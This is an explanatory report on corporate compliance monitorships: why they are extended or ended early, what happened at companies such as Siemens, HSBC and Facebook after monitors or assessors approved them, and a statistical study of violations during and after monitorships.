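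Root Martinez, the Duke professor who studies monitorships, doubts that courts will change this. In an interview for Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), she notes that appeals courts have overwhelmingly rejected trial judges' attempts to intervene because they think prosecutors should supervise these agreements. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists requested the reports on Ericsson, and the request was still pending a year later, according to its article *Telecom giant Ericsson to be monitored an extra year*.

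There are legitimate reasons to keep monitors' reports secret. The reports can contain customers' information and trade secrets, and employees may talk less freely if they expect their words to be published. Some defenders of secrecy add that the public doesn't need the reports because the government reads them on its behalf. Root Martinez suspects that companies also fear lawsuits from people who read about the problems the monitor found, though companies seldom say so.

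She proposes a separate, short public report at the end of each monitorship, posted on the websites of the company and the agency that required the monitor. It would explain what the monitor did, what the company did, and why the public should or should not trust the company now. The monitor would sign it and attest that it is true. She does not want the existing reports published, because monitors might then deliver their findings orally or leave out the difficult parts. Those reports can also be too long and technical for most readers.

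Volkswagen's criminal settlement over the diesel emissions scandal is a partial precedent, since it required the monitor's reports to be published. Root Martinez approves of the disclosure but would prefer shorter reports. Ideally, she would have Congress require public reports by statute, but she thinks that unlikely, so she suggests an SEC disclosure rule for listed companies and a policy from the White House budget office for federal agencies.

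A monitor who writes for the public will probably write more cautiously, especially if investors' lawyers are among the readers. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a company can announce in a press release that its monitorship ended successfully, and nobody outside can check the claim. The Justice Department could also take the smaller step of adding three columns to its list of monitors: the date each monitorship ended, any extension, and whether the monitor certified the program. It has argued that publishing more about monitorships could interfere with monitors' work, but it's hard to see how publishing an end date would do that.

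### Why monitorships run long

The known cases show four reasons for an extension: the company hasn't finished its program, it has broken the agreement, the monitor needs more time to test, or new misconduct has come to light. The reasons overlap, and the company and the government don't always give the same one.

| Company | Monitor's start and original term | Extension | Main reason | What followed |
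|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomet | 2012, under a three-year agreement | Two extensions, the first in 2015 | New bribery allegations | Second agreement and new monitor in 2017 |
| Bilfinger | 2014, under a three-year agreement | Two years, from 2016 | More time to meet the monitorship's terms | Monitoring continued |
| Odebrecht | 2017, three years | Nine months | Program unfinished, recommendations not carried out | Monitor certified, November 2020 |
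| Embraer | 2017, three years | 90 days | Monitor needed to finish testing | New end date of April 22, 2020 |
| ZTE | 2017, three years | Two years, by a judge | Violation of probation | Probation ended in 2022 |
| Ericsson | 2020, three years | One year | Breaches of the agreement, more time to test | Monitor certified, 2024 |

Odebrecht's extension is the best documented. The company, which had run a secret unit to pay bribes, pleaded guilty in December 2016, and its monitor began a three-year term on February 20, 2017. A month before the term ended, prosecutors notified the company that it had failed to meet its obligations. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Odebrecht S.A* (2020), a joint letter to the court, gives two grounds. Odebrecht had not carried out recommendations it had agreed to or allowed the monitor to complete the monitorship. It had also failed to put in place,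 throughout its operations, a program designed to prevent and detect bribery.

Odebrecht acknowledged its failures and accepted a 270-day extension, to November 16, 2020. It had little choice, although the extension was voluntary according to the letter. The plea agreement let the government impose an extension of up to a year without the company's consent, and prosecutors kept the right to declare a breach and prosecute.

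Two days after that date, the company announced that the monitor had certified the program as reasonably "designed and implemented." It also reported that the monitor's work over the whole term had covered more than 900 interviews, about 30,000 documents and more than 5,000 tested transactions. Willkie's *Odebrecht monitorship comes to a close* (2020) summarizes the announcement. These totals don't show how many of the tests took place after the company had fixed the problems that prosecutors described in January.

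The extension may have worked as prosecutors intended, with a credible threat pushing a company that had resisted its monitor to finish its compliance program. But ten months is a short time to go from lacking an adequate program to having one that works across a conglomerate, and much of that time fell in the first year of the pandemic, when site visits were difficult. The plea agreement would have let the government add only about three more months. These facts don't prove that the monitor certified too soon, but anyone relying on the certificate would want to know how long the last controls had been running.

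Ericsson's extension followed two breaches of its 2019 agreement. In October 2021 the Justice Department told the company that it had failed to hand over certain documents and information. A few months later the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners published leaked internal records of suspected corruption in more than a dozen further countries, including payments to smuggle equipment through territory held by the Islamic State in Iraq. Within days the department told Ericsson it had breached the agreement again by not fully disclosing what it knew about Iraq. In December 2022 the company announced that the monitor would stay until June 2024.

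Ericsson's *Overview of monitors and monitorship extensions* (2022) gives a more favorable explanation, saying the company "welcomed" the extra year as time to implement and thoroughly test its new controls in all its markets. The Justice Department declined to answer ICIJ's questions about the reason for the extension. Both explanations may be true, since a company can be behind schedule on its program and also withhold information. But the breaches concerned Ericsson's candor with prosecutors, not whether its controls would stop a bribe. Compliance Week's *All compliance monitorship articles* records that the monitor later certified the program and the monitorship ended.

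Embraer's 90-day extension looks more routine. The company and the Justice Department agreed to it so that the monitor could finish testing for the final report. MTS and the department agreed to extend its monitorship by a year, and Compliance Week also calls that extension voluntary. After Odebrecht, readers can infer little from the word "voluntary", because a company that knows prosecutors can impose an extension has good reason to agree to one.

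Biomet already had a monitor when new allegations of foreign bribery emerged. Prosecutors extended the monitorship twice, but in 2017, after Biomet had merged with Zimmer, another device maker, the combined company entered a new agreement and received a different monitor. Biomet is the clearest failure among the six, though the monitorship did ensure that someone independent was there to examine the new allegations.

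In October 2018 a judge added two years to the term of ZTE's monitor after the company violated a condition of its probation, according to Compliance Week's *All corporate monitor articles*. ZTE had pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions, and its monitor answered to the court, so the judge could extend the term without an agreement between prosecutors and the company.

Critics of extensions ask whether companies still fear prosecution if the usual penalty for missing an obligation is more time to meet it. The concern is fair, and Biomet's second agreement strengthens it. But prosecutors chose these settlements to avoid the damage that a trial could do to employees and customers, and that reason still applies when a company falls behind. Prosecutors can still bring charges during an extension, and the company keeps paying for the monitor. Longer monitorships may also do more good,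 since Gallo and colleagues associate them with more lasting changes in companies' ethics and compliance norms.

Extensions also give monitors a conflict of interest, because they earn more if the work continues. A recommendation to extend may still be correct. Prosecutors decide whether to extend, which is some protection, but they rely heavily on what the monitor tells them.

### The 2025 review and Glencore's early release

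In early 2025 the Justice Department began considering whether monitorships should end sooner. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered a review of existing monitorships as part of a wider look at the Biden administration's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). The department told monitors to stop work while it decided, and asked them about their efforts and budgets. In separate meetings with senior officials, companies and monitors could each argue for ending the monitorship or keeping it. Reuters' *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* also described a pause and an informal review.

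Glencore's release from monitoring came first. The Swiss-based trader had pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and market manipulation and had accepted a monitor for each, both for three years. On March 19, 2025, prosecutors in Connecticut told the court that they were ending the market manipulation monitorship that day. The Department of Justice's one-paragraph *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) cites only "the facts and circumstances" and the government's "sole discretion" under the plea agreement. The bribery monitorship also ended early.

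Neither monitor is known to have certified Glencore's program. The government's notice doesn't mention a certificate. In a statement quoted in Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore's monitorship early*, Glencore refers to "significant progress" over two years and thanks the department for recognizing it. Odebrecht and Ericsson both announced their certificates, and Glencore would have had strong reason to do the same. The monitors most likely had not yet given a final certification, although an unpublished one is possible.

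Nicodemus reports in *Glencore compliance monitorships ended early by DOJ* that the monitorships ended more than a year early, so the monitors had worked for less than two years of a three-year term. A monitor normally uses the final year to check that earlier fixes have lasted. Nicodemus suggests that Glencore may have met certain targets for its compliance program, which would be a sensible reason for early release, but the department has not confirmed this.

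The best argument for ending the monitorships is their cost. Bloomberg Law found from Glencore's annual reports that the company paid a combined $142 million for the two monitors in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, another year would have cost about $71 million, which might have added little safety if the main controls were already working. Three years is also a convention, and there's no reason to think every company needs exactly that long. Agreements such as MoneyGram's have long allowed early release if circumstances change enough.

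Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, argued more broadly that monitors can become adversaries of the companies they oversee and "stray from their core mission," according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*. This is a good reason to control a monitor's budget and scope, which his May 2025 memorandum set out to do. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a monitor before the last review, because a company with an expensive, quarrelsome monitor can still have an inadequate program.

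The way the department released Glencore also weakens the case. Unlike MoneyGram's clause, the Glencore notice states no condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department was rewarding good work or changing its policy. The timing invites suspicion, because in February the president had ordered a pause in enforcement of the foreign bribery law and companies were pressing for relief from their monitors. Other companies may conclude that they should wait for a friendlier administration instead of finishing work on their compliance programs. A short public statement of what the monitors had and had not tested would have answered much of this criticism.

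Department officials decided to keep the monitors at TD Bank and Balfour Beatty Communities, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the decision. TD Bank had settled only the previous autumn. Balfour Beatty, which manages military housing, had pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding the armed forces, and members of Congress were interested in the case. These decisions suggest that officials looked at cases individually, but it isn't clear whether the state of a company's program, the type of crime or politics mattered most. In May the department confirmed that it was considering early termination for all existing corporate agreements and monitorships, according to Davis Polk.

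The government can also shorten a monitor's time by approving the monitor late. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* reports that when the Justice Department rejects a candidate, the company must find and interview a replacement, and several offices must then review the new slate. Former officials told the outlet that the department used to try to have a monitor ready when the agreement's term began. A monitor who arrives late misses the period when the company is planning how to fix its compliance program. The defense contractor RTX settled in 2024 and still had no monitor in April 2025. If the term runs from the date of the agreement, each month of vetting reduces the time left for testing by a month.

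### When the law sets the end date

PG&E, which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California, left supervision because its term had expired. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the investigation, and in January 2017 it began five years of probation with a court-appointed monitor.

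While PG&E was on probation, its equipment started a series of wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over that fire. As the probation neared its end in January 2022, the supervising judge, William Alsup, wrote that the effort to rehabilitate PG&E had failed and that the company remained a danger to the state.

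PG&E's probation ended anyway, because federal law limits probation for a felony to five years and the company had served all five. ZTE's judge added two years to an original three, the most that the same limit allowed. PG&E's case differs from a typical bribery settlement because its monitor was helping a court supervise a convicted company whose failures could start fires. But prosecutors who rely on an agreement also face a limit. Odebrecht's plea agreement allowed at most one extra year, after which the government would have had to release the company, persuade it to sign a new agreement, or prosecute.

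A monitor who has doubts near such a limit can't simply ask for as much time as the program needs. The monitor can refuse to certify, but the refusal may have no effect if supervision is about to expire and prosecutors don't want a trial. A certificate signed in the last weeks of a term may therefore come from a monitor who was satisfied months earlier or from one who wanted another round of tests. A company released early can also have a sound program but no certificate.

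## What happened at companies after certification

Several large companies have faced new allegations after a monitor or another outside assessor approved their controls. Such a case has three possible explanations.

When a company breaks the law after certification, the certificate may have been wrong because the program was already inadequate when the monitor signed, perhaps because the company hid a weakness or the monitor was too lenient. Or the program may have been adequate at the time but decayed after the company cut its staff or stopped using its controls. The misconduct may also have been outside the certificate's scope, as when a company with a certified anti-bribery program breaks pollution law. Even a reasonably designed program can miss some violations, so a single bribe may not mean that any of these things happened.

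It is usually easy to check what a certification covered by reading the settlement. It is much harder to tell whether the certification was wrong when the monitor made it or the program deteriorated afterward. That requires internal records showing when a control stopped working. Monitors' reports might contain those records, but most of the reports are secret.

| Company | What the assessor examined | Assessor's conclusion | Later record | Inside the scope? |
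|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Anti-corruption program | Certified; last report October 2012 | Alleged bribery through resellers in China | Yes |
| Volkswagen | Program against fraud and environmental violations, excluding Porsche | Certified September 2020 | No known new violation of this kind | Not applicable |
| Daimler | Anti-bribery program | Monitorship ended in 2013 | Diesel emissions case settled in 2020 | No |
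| HSBC | Program against money laundering and sanctions violations | No known final certification | British penalty in 2021 for weak transaction monitoring | Same subject, but British law |
| Facebook | Privacy controls, February 2015 to February 2017 | Controls effective | Cambridge Analytica affair | Yes |
| Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | Past payments involving sanctioned countries | Consultant removed a warning from the report | Penalties for consultant and bank in 2014 | Yes |

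### Siemens and its Chinese resellers

Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, became Siemens's monitor after its 2008 bribery settlement. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the terms in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, a ruling on access to his papers. Waigel had to make the usual certification, limited to anti-corruption laws, after each follow-up review. He delivered four annual reports, the last on October 12, 2012. Siemens adopted all 152 of his recommendations, and the Justice Department ended the monitorship that December. In its second ruling, *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018), the court described him as certifying every year that Siemens was complying with its plea agreement.

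Norway's finance ministry had put Siemens on a watch list for the country's sovereign wealth fund because of its corruption cases. The Council on Ethics, which advises on the fund's investments, followed those cases and met Waigel and the company every year. In June 2012 it recommended taking Siemens off the list, in a document that Backer (2013) reproduces in English. The council made its own judgment but drew partly on the same people and information as the monitor, so its approval adds only modest support for the certificate.

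100Reporters (2021), the news organization that had sued for the monitor's papers, reached a less favorable conclusion after examining Siemens's sales of medical equipment to state-owned hospitals in China. Siemens often sold through import-export companies, some of which the hospitals chose. These companies could charge the hospitals far more than they paid Siemens and use part of the difference to bribe the officials who arranged the purchases.

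Siemens had a screening system that should have caught risky resellers. In a brochure about its compliance program, Siemens (2019) describes a uniform risk assessment for every business partner that acts as an intermediary with customers, and reports about 17,000 registered partners. But in June 2010, during Waigel's second year, two senior compliance officers issued a memo that exempted three of the four arrangements Siemens used with import-export companies in China. They conceded in a footnote that the reseller and the hospital might "make other dealings under the table."

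Waigel had already warned Siemens about resellers that customers chose. Meng-Lin Liu, a former compliance officer at Siemens's health care business in China, told 100Reporters that Waigel's first report recommended a review of the company's controls over them. Siemens's review found several warning signs, and the company then issued the memo. In October 2011 Waigel recorded all his first-year recommendations as fully implemented. If Liu's account is right, Siemens satisfied the recommendation by conducting the review, even though the weakness remained. Monitors can avoid this problem by recommending a result, such as screening every reseller, and then testing whether the company achieved it.

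At about the time the monitorship ended, a Siemens manager offered a hospital president 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for help in winning bids, according to a Chinese court verdict. In 2013 a senior sales manager whom Siemens had dismissed over alleged corruption emailed dozens of colleagues to ask where the money was going when hospitals paid much more than Siemens received.

The allegations fall within the certificate's scope because American law treats employees of state-owned hospitals as foreign officials. The exemption dates from the middle of the monitorship, so decay after certification is a poor explanation. The evidence suggests the certificate was wrong but doesn't prove it. Siemens revised its policy on business partners in fiscal 2011 and may have closed the gap before Waigel's last report. Waigel may also have known about the exemption and thought it reasonable, since the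 hospitals, not Siemens, had engaged these resellers. Liu had sued the company for retaliation, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution.

Siemens told 100Reporters that it acts against distributors whenever it finds misconduct and that its compliance system was "adequately conceived." No American authority is known to have brought a new bribery case against the company since 2008. Waigel's unredacted reports might show whether he examined the exemption, but the released pages are mostly blacked out.

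### Volkswagen since 2020

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 over software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. Its monitor, Larry Thompson, was a former US deputy attorney general. Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* reports that he and the Justice Department granted a 90-day extension so the company could fully test its new measures and adjust them where necessary.

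Thompson's certification became public on September 14, 2020. According to MarkLines' *Volkswagen AG completes Independent Compliance Monitorship with U.S. authorities*, he certified that Volkswagen had met its commitment to design and implement a program to prevent and detect violations of anti-fraud and environmental laws. The monitorship excluded two companies in the group, Porsche AG and Porsche Cars North America, according to *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*, by Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm of one of Thompson's deputies. A later emissions violation at Porsche would therefore not count against his certificate, although the public would probably see it as another Volkswagen scandal.

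Thompson also audited the company's compliance with its civil environmental settlements. Volkswagen says his last audit, in June 2020, found no new violations of those settlements. The audit gave outsiders some information about results as well as about the program. In a statement the company published, Thompson said that lasting success would "require continued vigilance."

No authority is known to have found new fraud or emissions cheating at Volkswagen since then. In 2021 the European Commission fined the group for colluding with other German carmakers over emissions-cleaning technology from 2009 to 2014. That collusion took place before the certification and broke competition law, which the certification did not cover.

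Six years without a known violation is encouraging, but Volkswagen sold cars with the original cheating software in the United States for longer than that before regulators exposed it. Regulators now test more cars on the road, so they would probably catch similar software sooner. Volkswagen also stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States after the scandal, which removed the main opportunity to repeat the offense there. The compliance program is therefore at most part of the reason for the clean record.

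### Daimler's diesel cars

In 2010, Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, settled US charges that it had bribed officials in at least 22 countries. Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, monitored its anti-bribery controls until 2013.

In 2020 Daimler agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by U.S. and California authorities that it had sold about 250,000 diesel cars and vans, from model years 2009 to 2016, with undisclosed software that affected their emissions. Daimler denied the allegations. If they were true, the company was selling these vehicles throughout Freeh's three years as its monitor.

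This misconduct was outside Freeh's scope, so whatever he concluded about bribery could have been correct while other employees were breaking environmental law. No authority is known to have found new foreign bribery at Daimler since he left, so the company's record in the area he monitored looks fairly good.

Some parts of a compliance program apply to every kind of law, including its hotline, its disciplinary system and the independence of its compliance staff. An engineer worried about emissions software could in principle have used the same hotline as a salesman worried about a bribe. The diesel case is therefore weak evidence against those general parts. It is much stronger evidence against treating an anti-bribery certificate as covering the whole company, a mistake investors and customers might easily make if they knew only that a monitorship had ended successfully.

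### HSBC's release without a known certificate

HSBC's later record is a poor test of certification because its monitor, former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, seems never to have certified the bank. In 2012 HSBC admitted letting Latin American drug cartels launder at least $881 million through its accounts and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement.

In April 2016, prosecutors told the court that Cherkasky "remains unable to certify" HSBC's program against money laundering and sanctions violations, as Malay Mail (2016) reported. The prosecutors also credited the bank with significant progress. In late 2017, his team sent the Justice Department a long letter about the bank's failings, according to two people who described it to BuzzFeed News. One of them called it a "five-year compilation of errors."

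The agreement expired that December and the court dismissed the charges. Cherkasky delivered his fourth annual follow-up report in February 2018, two months after the dismissal (HSBC 2018). BuzzFeed News reports that the bank told shareholders he had found it was still not "adequately managing financial crime risk." This evidence suggests he was ready to certify that HSBC had improved, but not that its program met the standard. He could have issued an unpublished certificate, but that would be hard to reconcile with his finding.

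The Justice Department had some grounds for releasing the bank. It concluded that HSBC had met its obligations under the agreement, which is a separate question from whether the monitor could certify the program. HSBC had expanded its financial crime staff from a few hundred to about 5,000. Outside supervision also continued after the criminal case ended, because Cherkasky stayed on for a time under separate orders from the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). But the department was still investigating how the bank had handled a corporate customer's accounts, after Cherkasky's country reviews had raised possible violations. Prosecutors would have had more influence over the bank if the old charges had still been pending.

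Later findings largely support the monitor's doubts. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) fined HSBC's British bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its automated monitoring of transactions from March 2010 to March 2018. Throughout that period, HSBC failed to check whether the data going into the systems was complete and accurate. It also set some thresholds so high that the rules that used them could hardly ever flag a suspicious payment.

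In 2016 the bank introduced new detection rules that took account of Cherkasky's recommendations, but it didn't properly test their thresholds. Design faults in two of the rules also contributed to a backlog of overdue alerts. The FCA stressed that it was enforcing British rules that had not been part of the American case. But Cherkasky was examining the bank's money laundering controls worldwide and also reported to the FCA, so the failures were in the area he was assessing. Nearly all of them came before his American mandate ended.

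HSBC may also have kept important information from its monitor. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Money-laundering ring pushed $4billion through HSBC* (2021) describes an internal report on a suspected laundering network that received about $4.2 billion between 2014 and 2017. The network still had sixty open accounts at HSBC when the internal investigation ended in April 2017. Former members of the monitor's team said that HSBC never told them about the network. HSBC replied that it reported suspected money laundering to local authorities as appropriate and that a monitor "serves a different role." A careful monitor who did not know about such a report could still wrongly certify a bank.

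Leaked reports that HSBC filed with the US Treasury are harder to interpret. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* draws on 73 of these suspicious activity reports from 2012 to 2017. Banks file them when they suspect wrongdoing, so a report is not proof of a crime and can be a sign that detection is working. But some of HSBC's reports didn't identify who owned its own customers. The bank also kept serving an investment scheme after its compliance staff had reported suspicions that it was a fraud. Four days after the bank's third known report, a court issued an order aimed at freezing the scheme's accounts, but the scheme still withdrew more than $7 million from HSBC over the following week. HSBC detected suspicious activity without preventing it, much as MoneyGram did when its executives kept open outlets that its fraud staff wanted to close.

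In January 2018, a month after the dismissal, HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement, this time over conduct outside Cherkasky's scope. The case concerned fraud in two foreign exchange transactions in 2010 and 2011, before the first monitorship. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, HSBC gained $46.4 million from the two clients involved. Prosecutors decided that a monitor was unnecessary because the bank had improved its controls and would report on them itself.

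### Facebook's privacy assessment

Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, gave the kind of clear approval that HSBC's monitor seems to have withheld. PwC assessed the company's controls from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they met the reasonable assurance standard in the FTC's 2012 privacy order.

In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned from a newspaper that an academic named Aleksandr Kogan had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Kogan had collected the data through a personality quiz app, mostly in 2014. The app gathered information about the people who took the quiz and about their friends, most of whom had never used the app. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. It asked for the data to be deleted but didn't tell the public until March 2018, when journalists were about to publish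 the story.

Kogan collected most of the data before the assessment period began, and Facebook had since restricted apps' access to information about users' friends, so the controls PwC assessed may have been better than those Kogan had exploited. But Facebook's response to the misuse fell within the period, and a company's control over outside developers is an obvious subject for a privacy assessment.

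In 2019 the FTC brought a new case alleging that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, hadn't adequately screened outside developers, and had let some of them keep access to friends' data into 2018. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle without admitting the allegations. If the FTC was right, PwC's conclusion was wrong. Later deterioration in the program can't explain the error, because the alleged weaknesses existed during the two years, all of which PwC's statement covered.

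The settlement also requires future assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and bars them from relying primarily on what Facebook's management tells them. The FTC must approve the choice of assessor. These changes suggest that the agency thought the earlier assessments had depended too much on the company's own account.

### The softened report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ

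An assessor can also find a problem and then remove it from the report. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, a large Japanese bank, hired PwC's consulting arm to review its past dollar payments for links to countries under American sanctions, and submitted the report to regulators in 2008.

New York's Department of Financial Services later investigated how PwC had written the report. During the review, PwC had learned that bank staff had written instructions to strip payment messages of information that would reveal a link to a sanctioned country. This threatened the whole review, because a search of the messages could miss any payment whose message had been altered. In an early draft, PwC warned that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions from the start.

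Under pressure from the bank, PwC removed the warning and wrote instead in the final report that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data. In August 2014 PwC's consulting arm agreed to pay $25 million and, for two years, to take no new consulting work at banks the department regulated. That November the bank agreed to pay $315 million for misleading regulators, on top of the $250 million it had paid in 2013 over the payments themselves.

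The report concerned past payments instead of the current compliance program, so it wasn't a final certification. It is still a clear example of a wrong assessment, because the regulator could compare the draft with the final version. The consultant had noticed the problem, so more testing wouldn't have prevented the error.

A criminal monitor, who reports directly to prosecutors, is better protected from this kind of pressure. But the company can still dispute findings before a report is final. Keeping the drafts and the company's comments on them would let prosecutors check what changed.

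### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

None of the six cases is a clear example of decay. Decay may be rare, but it is also the hardest of the three explanations to document. An investigator would need good evidence that a control worked on the date of the certificate, and evidence of when it stopped working. After the monitor leaves, there may be nobody outside the company testing the control.

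The cases also can't show how often certificates fail, because they became well known through scandals, leaks and lawsuits. Suppose forty certified companies each have a one-in-ten chance of a serious, publicized violation over the next decade. About four would have one, and an account of only those four would make certification look useless, even though the other companies had no publicized violation.

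BuzzFeed News identified 17 other financial institutions that had received deferred prosecution agreements for money laundering or sanctions violations since 2010. At least four of them, or 24%, later broke the law again and paid fines. BuzzFeed News didn't limit the group to institutions that a monitor had certified, so the figure isn't a failure rate for certification.

Undetected violations create the opposite problem by making companies look better than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of certified companies commit another serious violation and that outsiders discover one in three of those cases. Then 10% of the companies would have a known violation, and about 22% of the remaining 90% would have broken the law again without being caught (20 ÷ 90). This problem is especially serious for bribery. A formerly monitored company may also attract more attention from regulators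 and journalists, which would make its record look worse than that of a similar company under less scrutiny.

A single company's history also can't show what would have happened without a monitor. HSBC's controls had serious weaknesses in 2018, but they were probably better than in 2012, and Cherkasky may have been responsible for some of the improvement. Volkswagen might have stayed out of trouble after 2020 even without Thompson, because the scandal had already cost it tens of billions of dollars.

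## Statistical evidence on violations during and after monitorships

Gallo and colleagues compared listed companies that had monitors with listed companies that didn't. They believe their study is the first to test whether monitors reduce later violations. The monitored companies had fewer violations while the monitor was on site but no clear advantage afterward.

There is some evidence that violations fall during monitorships, though there are other plausible explanations for the drop. The evidence that the drop disappears afterward is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The study didn't look at final certifications, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether a certificate predicts how a company will behave.

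### What the Justice Department chose to count

The Justice Department could have gathered much of this evidence itself. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) covered 152 of the department's agreements and found that the department had no measures of what they achieved. The report suggested that the department could track whether companies repeated the criminal behavior during or after their agreements, or whether they carried out the terms. Carrying out the terms would be a proxy for reform, because many agreements require better controls and training. Ford and Hess (2009) likewise wrote that the debate over monitors lacked research on whether monitorships achieve their goals.

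The department adopted the easier measure. Its first annual report on the agreements, produced in December 2010, gave the numbers that had ended successfully and unsuccessfully in fiscal year 2010. GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, although the report's figures didn't show how many companies had reoffended.

Whether a company completes its agreement is a poor test of a monitor's certificate. Prosecutors rely partly on the monitor when they decide whether the company has completed the agreement, so the certificate influences the result that would be used to check it. HSBC's 2012 agreement would count as a success on this measure, even though its monitor seems never to have certified the bank.

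### How the 2023 study compared companies

Of the study's 193 agreements, 59 (31%) required a monitor. Foreign bribery was the most common offense and accounted for 27 of the 59 monitors.

Gallo and colleagues took their count of violations from Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties from 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. The average company had 46 but the median was 20, because a few companies had hundreds. The researchers dropped one company, Alpha Natural Resources, which had 3,840.

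Their method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitored companies average 4.0 violations a year before their agreements and 3.0 during them, while unmonitored companies go from 4.0 to 3.5. The monitored companies improved by 1.0, but the others improved by 0.5 without a monitor, perhaps because getting caught had frightened them too. The method credits monitors only with the extra improvement:

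(3.0 − 4.0) − (3.5 − 4.0) = −0.5

All the companies in the study had signed agreements with prosecutors and risked charges if they broke them. The subtraction should therefore remove most of the effect of that threat and leave the effect of having a monitor. This works only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without monitors. Nobody can check that directly, but the study found no significant difference between the groups' violations before the agreements, which makes the assumption somewhat more plausible.

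The real calculation also adjusts for each company's usual number of violations, for changes that affected every company in a given year, and for features such as size and profitability. It uses the logarithm of the number of violations, so the results can be converted into percentages. The simplest estimate for the period of the agreement is −0.267. Since e^−0.267 is about 0.77, monitored companies had roughly 23% fewer violations than expected from the comparison.

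Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies in worse trouble, so the researchers repeated the analysis on more similar groups. They first sorted companies by size, settlement amount, board independence, whether they had reported their own offense, and whether prosecutors had required changes to the board. They then compared monitored and unmonitored companies within each group. In a second version, they gave some unmonitored companies more weight than others so that the unmonitored companies as a whole had a similar profile to the monitored ones.

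A third version compared companies whose agreements imposed similar compliance duties. The researchers measured similarity from the text of the agreements after removing the passages about monitors. They also matched companies on integrity before the monitor's appointment, which they measured from the language executives used in calls with investors. The main result held in each case.

### Fewer violations during the monitorship, and an uncertain return

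The table gives the main comparisons. The ranges come from repeating each analysis with different adjustments. The figures for the later period are the study's published estimates converted into percentages.

| Comparison | While the agreement was in force | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% fewer violations | 3–10% fewer |
| Companies sorted into similar groups | 23–25% fewer | 10–14% fewer |
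| Weighted comparison | 25–32% fewer | From 9% fewer to 2% more |
| Similar agreement texts | 18–19% fewer | About 2% fewer |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. Gallo and colleagues conclude that companies return to their earlier level of violations.

That conclusion may be right, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. The simplest analysis estimates about 9% fewer violations in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26% fewer to 12% more. That interval includes the 23% reduction from the monitorship itself, so this analysis doesn't rule out that the whole benefit lasted. The paper doesn't seem to report a direct test of whether the two periods differ. In every row of the table, though, the estimated reduction is smaller after the monitor leaves,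 so the benefit probably fades at least somewhat.

The paper reports a reduction of 8 to 12 violations per company, which is 18–25% of the average of 46. But companies accumulated those 46 violations over twenty years, and the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At the average rate, a company would have about six violations in that time, so an 18–25% reduction would be between one and one and a half violations.

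The researchers also looked for changes in companies' norms of ethics and compliance. They used a language model to find words related to "ethics" and "compliance," then measured how often executives used them in the question-and-answer part of calls with investors, where answers are less scripted. This measure rose by 24–28% at monitored companies while the monitor was there, but the researchers report that the improvement did not last either.

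The published estimates don't show a decline, however. In one version, the increase was 0.261 during the monitorship and 0.273 afterward. In the other, it was 0.314 and 0.339. The later figures are slightly higher, but they are less precise and so are no longer statistically significant. The measure is also indirect, because investors probably ask about the monitor while there is one, and an executive who answers will talk about compliance whether or not anyone at the company behaves differently.

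The paper also argues that monitors reduce violations by changing these norms, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect is small and only marginally significant, and its sign in the published table is positive, which would ordinarily mean more violations.

Among the monitored companies, the improvement in norms lasted longer when the monitor stayed longer or had done the job before, as about a quarter of the monitors had. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships* reports that Chen, the Justice Department's first compliance expert, came across a monitor in a very large case who had never worked on a monitorship and struggled to understand the limits of the role. But in the study, neither experience nor length of stay predicted fewer violations, though 59 monitorships may have been too few to detect an effect.

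### The cost in money and patents

Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2% of a company's annual net income. They base this estimate on press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers. The monitor's fees make up roughly $8 million to $11 million of the total, and the rest pays for lawyers, accountants and consultants.

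They also found a possible harmful side effect. After the monitor left, monitored companies applied for 43 fewer patents than the comparison group, and the value of their patents, judged by the stock market's reaction, fell by a relative 56%. Spending on research had already fallen during the monitorship. The researchers suggest that monitored companies avoid risky projects, and that managers may abandon their commitment to compliance partly because it interferes with such projects.

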